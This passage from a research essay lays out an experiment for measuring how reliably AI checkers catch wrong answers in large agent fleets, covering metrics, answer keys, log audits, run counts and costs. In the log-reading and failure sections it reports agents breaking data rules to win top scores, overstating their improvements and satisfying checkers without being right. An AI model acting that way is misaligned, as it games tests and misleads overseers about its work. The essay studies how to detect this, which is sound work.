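Fleets may not use their full computing budget, so the researchers should also record how much each one uses. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. The failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget.

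A control arm would replace the agents with deterministic stubs, the first of the substitutes described earlier. The worker stubs would submit the candidates from a real run in their original order, and a checker stub would return the recorded verdicts. The system should then produce the same answer as the real run. If it loses a candidate, merges one twice or records a crash as a rejection, the fault is in the coordinating software rather than the agents.

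### What to record

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False acceptance and false rejection | separately for each level of difficulty, from candidates with known answers |
| Precision | right answers delivered, divided by all answers delivered |
| Yield | right answers delivered, divided by all runs on problems that have one |
| Shared errors among workers | how often two workers on the same problem give the same wrong answer |
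| Shared errors among checkers | how often every checker accepts the same wrong candidate, compared with what independent checkers would do |
| Surviving errors | the share of merged pieces that still contain an error at the end |
| Cost per correct result | the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of right answers delivered |

If 100 runs cost $4,000 each and produce 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, each right answer costs about $13,300, not including the cost of finding out which 20 are wrong.

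To measure the errors that checkers share, researchers have to know which candidates are wrong and measure how often the checkers agree on those. Overall agreement is not enough. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations of mathematical statements into Lean, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of them. The checkers would agree this often whether they were both excellent or both missed the same errors.

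There are also measures of how steadily an agent performs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to define 12 of them. One, outcome consistency, comes from running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

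An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. A fleet that always fails would therefore score 1, so this score needs to be reported with the yield.

Another measure is how often the agent states more confidence in a success than in a failure, across all pairs of one success and one failure. Guessing would give 50%. For a fleet, this would show whether the owner can use the agents' stated confidence to decide which answers to check first.

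Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over two years of model releases, but reliability improved only a little. On a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the newest models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. The study tested single agents, but the same measures would work for a fleet if researchers treated each run of the whole fleet as one attempt.

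### Finding the truth on hard problems

All of these measurements depend on knowing which answers are right. There are four practical ways to know this on hard problems, and they have different weaknesses, so the experiment should use more than one.

Researchers could withhold the mechanical check (Lean or the final test suite) while the fleet works and its checkers judge the result as usual, then apply it afterwards. This works best when the task is to build something, such as a program or a schedule that meets certain conditions, because a second program can test the result directly.

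Checking with Lean is less reliable for a written proof, because someone first has to translate it. The translation may fail even if the proof is correct, or the translator may repair a flaw, so that a wrong proof is counted as correct.

The formal statement can also differ from the intended one, so, as *Turing Agent* (2026) notes, someone has to compare the two. Proving each statement from the other isn't enough to show that they mean the same thing, because a proof can ignore its premise. For example, "the square root of 2 is irrational" can be proved from "there are infinitely many primes" without using the fact about primes. When *SemantEq* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt such proofs with few restrictions, the model succeeded in both directions for as many as 45 of 104 pairs that had different meanings.

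*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds checks that try out actual numbers and look for conditions that nothing can satisfy. These checks caught errors that every language-model judge had missed. The checks can still pass a Lean statement that covers fewer cases than the original, so experts should approve the formal statements before the first run.

**Planted flaws.** Researchers can plant flaws in work of any difficulty and know exactly where they are. But a checker may catch planted flaws more easily than natural ones, as an earlier section explained. Researchers could estimate this gap by testing the same checker on both kinds, using problems with known answers. If it misses 5% of planted flaws and 20% of natural ones there, its score on planted flaws elsewhere probably greatly overstates how well it catches natural ones.

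Planted flaws are especially useful for studying what happens after an error gets past the checks. Researchers could put one false lemma into the shared copy of a project, then count how many workers build on it and measure how long one of them takes to remove it. They could repeat this with 10, 100 and 1,000 workers. Some projects should contain no planted flaw, since workers that expect planted flaws may start rejecting sound work.

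*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems with known answers from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are hard-to-guess numbers or expressions, and none was publicly available at the time. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web access.

The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they rechecked these answers with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

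Wrong answer keys can greatly inflate a checker's measured false acceptance rate. Suppose workers submit 1,000 candidates, 990 right and 10 wrong, and the checker accepts all the right ones and one wrong one. Its false acceptance rate is 10%. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, about 20 right candidates will be counted as wrong, and the checker will seem to have accepted 21 of 30 wrong candidates, or 70%.

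Benchmark errors are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had received a failing mark. Across three benchmarks that drew on public material, the model was at fault in only four of the 152 cases examined. In the other 148, the question, the answer key or the grading software was defective.

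An audit like this looks only at answers marked wrong, so it misses a bad key when the model makes the same mistake and is marked correct. This is a real risk when experts use AI to write the key, as some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* did. The fleet experiment should have experts re-examine a random sample of all answers, without knowing how the key or the fleet's checkers judged them. Any correction to a key should apply to every arm.

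These problems would be too easy even with a perfect answer key. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 without web access, so their work would contain very few wrong answers for a checker to catch. Chandra and colleagues also asked contributors to publish solutions to important open problems instead of donating them. Anyone who solves a problem that defeats the best models has a similar reason to publish the solution.

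One way to measure the checkers' reliability is to have one fleet try to prove a precise statement while another tries to prove its negation. At most one can be right, so if the checkers accept both proofs, they have made a mistake. Detecting the mistake doesn't require knowing whether the statement is true, so the method works even on open problems where no program can check the proofs.

The two statements have to be exact opposites. The versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI gave to its groups of agents were not. Fluids might always flow smoothly when left alone and still break down under some outside force, so separate groups could have correctly proved both claims. *Maestro* (2026), a system for writing formal proofs, accepts a claimed refutation only if it includes a compiled proof of the exact negation, with every condition, or a compiled counterexample that fits the original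 statement.

Contradictions reveal only some of the errors. Suppose researchers test 100 such pairs, and the checkers accept proofs of 30 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones. If these acceptances are independent, the checkers will accept both proofs in about six pairs, which the researchers would see as contradictions. The other 14 or so false proofs would look like ordinary successes.

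The researchers could estimate the rest from the two acceptance rates. The checkers accepted 50 proofs in 100 pairs, so the rates must add up to 0.5. They accepted both proofs in six pairs, so the rates must multiply to 0.06. The rates are therefore 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers would still have to assume that the lower rate belongs to the false statements, and that no pair is unusually likely to fool both sets of checkers.

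Pairs in which neither fleet succeeds provide no evidence about false acceptances. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a system that tries to prove a claim about a program and, if that fails, tries to prove the opposite. When both attempts fail, a person has to decide. On very hard problems, both fleets would probably fail in most pairs.

### Reading the logs

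A final answer can be right for a bad reason. A worker might have found the answer key online, or the system might have counted a crashed checker's missing response as approval. The researchers would therefore need to read the logs of what each agent saw and did.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how much faulty tasks can change a benchmark result. They examined a benchmark of airline customer-service tasks, looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse. Language models then judged whether the answers should have passed, and people checked each verdict. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

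Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what to look for, making sure the logs contain what is needed to detect it, and testing the automated reader against human judgements on logs not used to write its instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a similar procedure for checking whether an evaluation worked as intended.

A language model reading logs may itself be an unreliable checker. The best models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the long failed runs described earlier. A fleet's logs are therefore best used to answer narrow questions, such as whether an agent opened a forbidden file, which is much easier to find out than where its reasoning went wrong.

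A few runs that break the rules can determine which result a fleet delivers. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In one set of 312 runs, only ten broke the rules about using data, but these included the seven highest scores, so a fleet that picked the best score would have delivered a run that broke the rules.

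Agents' own reports can't replace the logs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 119 research runs and found that only 16% to 29% of the improvements agents claimed were real. Salunkhe and colleagues used an auditor that checks each claim in an agent's report and traces each number to the program that produced it. Its verdicts mostly matched human graders' verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is accurate enough to help sort thousands of logs, but not to establish an error rate of 1%.

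### How many runs and how many audits

Suppose auditors examine 300 accepted pieces of work and find no errors. The error rate might still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The usual rule is that after n items without an error,

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. A project of 1,000 pieces would need a rate below 0.01% to have a 90% chance of being entirely right, and showing that takes about 30,000 items with no errors. At ten minutes per item, auditing 300 would take 50 hours and auditing 30,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

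The rule assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only half of the errors, 300 clean items show only that the error rate is below about 2%. The rule also assumes that the items are independent. Three hundred items from one run could all be clean because that run happened to start with a good plan, so the auditors should take a few items from each of many runs.

For the same reason, the unit in this experiment is the run, not the agent. A thousand workers that share a plan are not separate tests of the system, because if the lead agent misunderstands the problem, they may all work on the wrong one.

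The number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

16 × variance / gap²

where the gap is the difference between the two success rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For success rates of 90% and 99%, the variance averages about 0.05 and the gap is 0.09, so each arm needs about 100 runs. With only ten runs each, there is a 32% chance that both arms would have perfect records. Telling 98% from 99% would take more than 2,000 runs per arm.

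Experiments with single agents have needed similar numbers of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that results varied more between identical runs of the same agent and model than between the averages of different agent-model combinations. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that ranking the combinations reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

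The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. For comparing methods of improving agents, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that two to six runs per method are enough to detect a gap of 6.6 percentage points, but that a gap of 1.2 points requires 33 to 181, depending on the benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends only nine runs to detect a gain of two points, but each run covers a benchmark of 500 tasks, whereas a fleet run delivers one answer.

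Repeating a few problems many times also gives less information than running many different problems once. Suppose a study does 100 runs, five on each of 20 problems, and results on the same problem have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for effective votes, those runs give about as much information as 56 independent ones. It would be better to use 100 different problems and give the same ones to every arm.

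Showing that checking does not get worse as a fleet grows takes even more data than showing that it does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) includes a plan with 288 pairs of tests, each repeated three times, which could detect a difference of about eight to ten percentage points. Showing that any difference is smaller than five points would take roughly 1,500 independent pairs. A small experiment that finds no significant difference between 10 and 1,000 workers is therefore weak evidence that fleet size doesn't matter.

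### What it would cost

An attempt cost about $4 in the VeriHarness experiments, so a run with 1,000 attempts would cost about $4,000. A hundred runs in each of 48 arms would cost about $19.2 million, excluding the cost of checking. If all three kinds of checker judged the same recorded candidates, the experiment would need only a third as many runs, which would cost about $6.4 million.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives said solving the Navier–Stokes problem cost "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the whole project's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, and repeating it 100 times would cost $650 million.

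A smaller experiment could answer much of the question. These are the costs for one level of difficulty:

| Part | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control runs with deterministic workers | none | machine time only |
| 100 recorded attempts at each of 100 problems | 10,000 | $40,000 |
| 100 live runs with 10 workers | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| 100 live runs with 100 workers | 10,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 live runs with 1,000 workers | 10,000 | $40,000 |

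The recorded attempts provide the most information for their cost, because once researchers know which attempts are right, they can test any number of checkers on them. Zhang and colleagues compared their checking methods this way and released all of their attempts. Researchers can also use the recordings to simulate a fleet whose workers never communicate, by drawing 10 or 100 attempts at a problem and letting the checkers choose among them.

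Live runs are still needed to see what happens when workers read one another's messages, revise rejected answers and build on merged work. Comparing ten live workers with ten recorded attempts at the same problem would isolate the effect of working together.

Ten runs with 1,000 workers are too few to measure a success rate well, but they could show that a prediction is wrong. Suppose the prediction from the smaller tests is that 5% of delivered answers will be wrong, and all ten runs deliver an answer. If four or more of those answers are wrong, the prediction is almost certainly false, because if it were true, that many errors would occur in only about one of every 1,000 such experiments.

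The table adds up to $124,000 for one level of difficulty, or about half a million dollars for four. It covers fairly short tasks. The Navier–Stokes agents each wrote about 13 million tokens, which would cost about $650 at the price Willison used. If the workers ran for that long, one level of difficulty would cost about $20 million. Researchers could use long tasks in a few of the live runs to see whether the results from short tasks still apply.

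### What would count as an answer

The researchers should set their thresholds before the first run, because almost any set of results will contain something encouraging. The right thresholds depend on what the owner wants to do with the answers. For an owner who wants to rely on them without further review, checking could be said to hold up if, on problems that a single attempt solves 1% of the time:

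- at least 95% of delivered answers are right at every fleet size
- the checkers reject no more than 20% of right candidates
- fleets deliver an answer to no more than 5% of the problems that have none
- precision with 1,000 workers is within five percentage points of precision with ten

With the 10% false rejection rate used in earlier examples, a checker can accept at most about one in 2,100 wrong candidates to reach 95% precision. The limit is stricter for problems with no right answer. If a fleet makes 1,000 independent attempts at such a problem, the checker can accept only about one in 20,000 wrong candidates.

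The recorded attempts at the hardest problems would include about 9,900 wrong candidates. If a checker accepted none of them, its false acceptance rate would probably be below 0.03%, which is low enough to meet the first threshold but not the third. This estimate is optimistic because many wrong attempts at the same problem will contain the same mistake. Sixty error-free answers delivered by the live fleets would be enough to show a precision of about 95%.

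Failure could take several forms, and they would call for different remedies:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The false acceptance rate rises on harder problems | the checkers cannot follow the harder material |
| The false acceptance rate is steady, but precision falls on harder problems | the checkers are as good as before, but too many wrong candidates reach them |
| Live fleets deliver more wrong answers than the same number of recorded attempts | workers spread errors, or learn to satisfy the checkers without being right |
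| Larger fleets deliver more answers to problems that have none | each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass |
| Control runs also deliver the wrong results | the machinery is at fault |

The answer may well differ by type of checker. If checkers that see the results of running the code meet the thresholds but copies of the workers' model do not, owners could trust fleets on work that can be tested by running it and keep reviewing the rest. If the plausible range for a result spans a threshold, the researchers should report that they don't yet know whether the checker meets it.

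### Could a team measure the parts and multiply?

Engineers often estimate a system's reliability from the failure rates of its parts. A team could measure how often its workers are right and how often each checker errs, then multiply the rates, without paying for a large run.

This would work if the parts failed independently and at the same rate on every problem. Suppose a checker accepts no wrong answers on nine problems out of ten, but 20% of wrong answers on the tenth. Its average false acceptance rate is 2%. Multiplying the averages for two such checkers predicts that both will accept 0.04% of wrong answers. They will actually both accept 0.4%, ten times as many, even if they never influence each other. Workers' errors are not independent either, since wrong steps tended to follow other wrong steps in the runs from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*.

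The objection is still a good reason to measure the parts first. Multiplying those measurements gives a prediction for each problem, which the live runs can test. If the predictions are accurate for 10 and 100 workers, and the few runs with 1,000 don't contradict them, teams could use this cheaper method for similar work. If the predictions fail, the gap between them and the live results shows how much harm the interactions do.

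### Work that no program can check

A more serious objection is that the experiment relies on problems with definite answers, while people want to use fleets for research, analysis and design, where problems often have no definite answer. A checker might be good at finding a false step in a proof but poor at noticing that an experiment cannot support its conclusion.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a method for evaluating this kind of work, which they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the main questions from two machine-learning papers and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. It had six days, $3,000 in model credit and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same question,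 and they reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled the engineering well, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests and drawn broad conclusions from weak negative results.

The agents also had AI review their drafts. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults the human authors later raised. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

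Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the stricter reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Two correct rejections are also compatible with a false acceptance rate as high as 78%. A larger test could also measure false rejections by including good human-written papers, anonymized and in the same format.

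Shadow evaluations have other limits. The human authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Each review takes an expert days, so nobody could use this method to audit 300 results, let alone 30,000.

It could instead come at the end of a series of tests in which the truth gets harder to establish. The same checkers would first judge mathematical arguments, with Lean hidden from them, and then programs with hidden tests. Next, they would judge attempts to reproduce published experiments, as in the benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, but with the published numbers removed from the paper. Finally, they would judge a few dozen papers from shadow evaluations. If their error rates stayed about the same through the first three stages, it would be more reasonable to expect similar rates in the fourth, and the experts' reviews could reveal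 a large difference. If the rates rose at each stage, owners should expect even higher rates on open-ended research.

Good results on checkable problems could not prove that a fleet is reliable on uncheckable ones. Bad results would be more decisive, because if a fleet's checkers often accept wrong answers to precise questions, its owner has little reason to trust them on vague ones.
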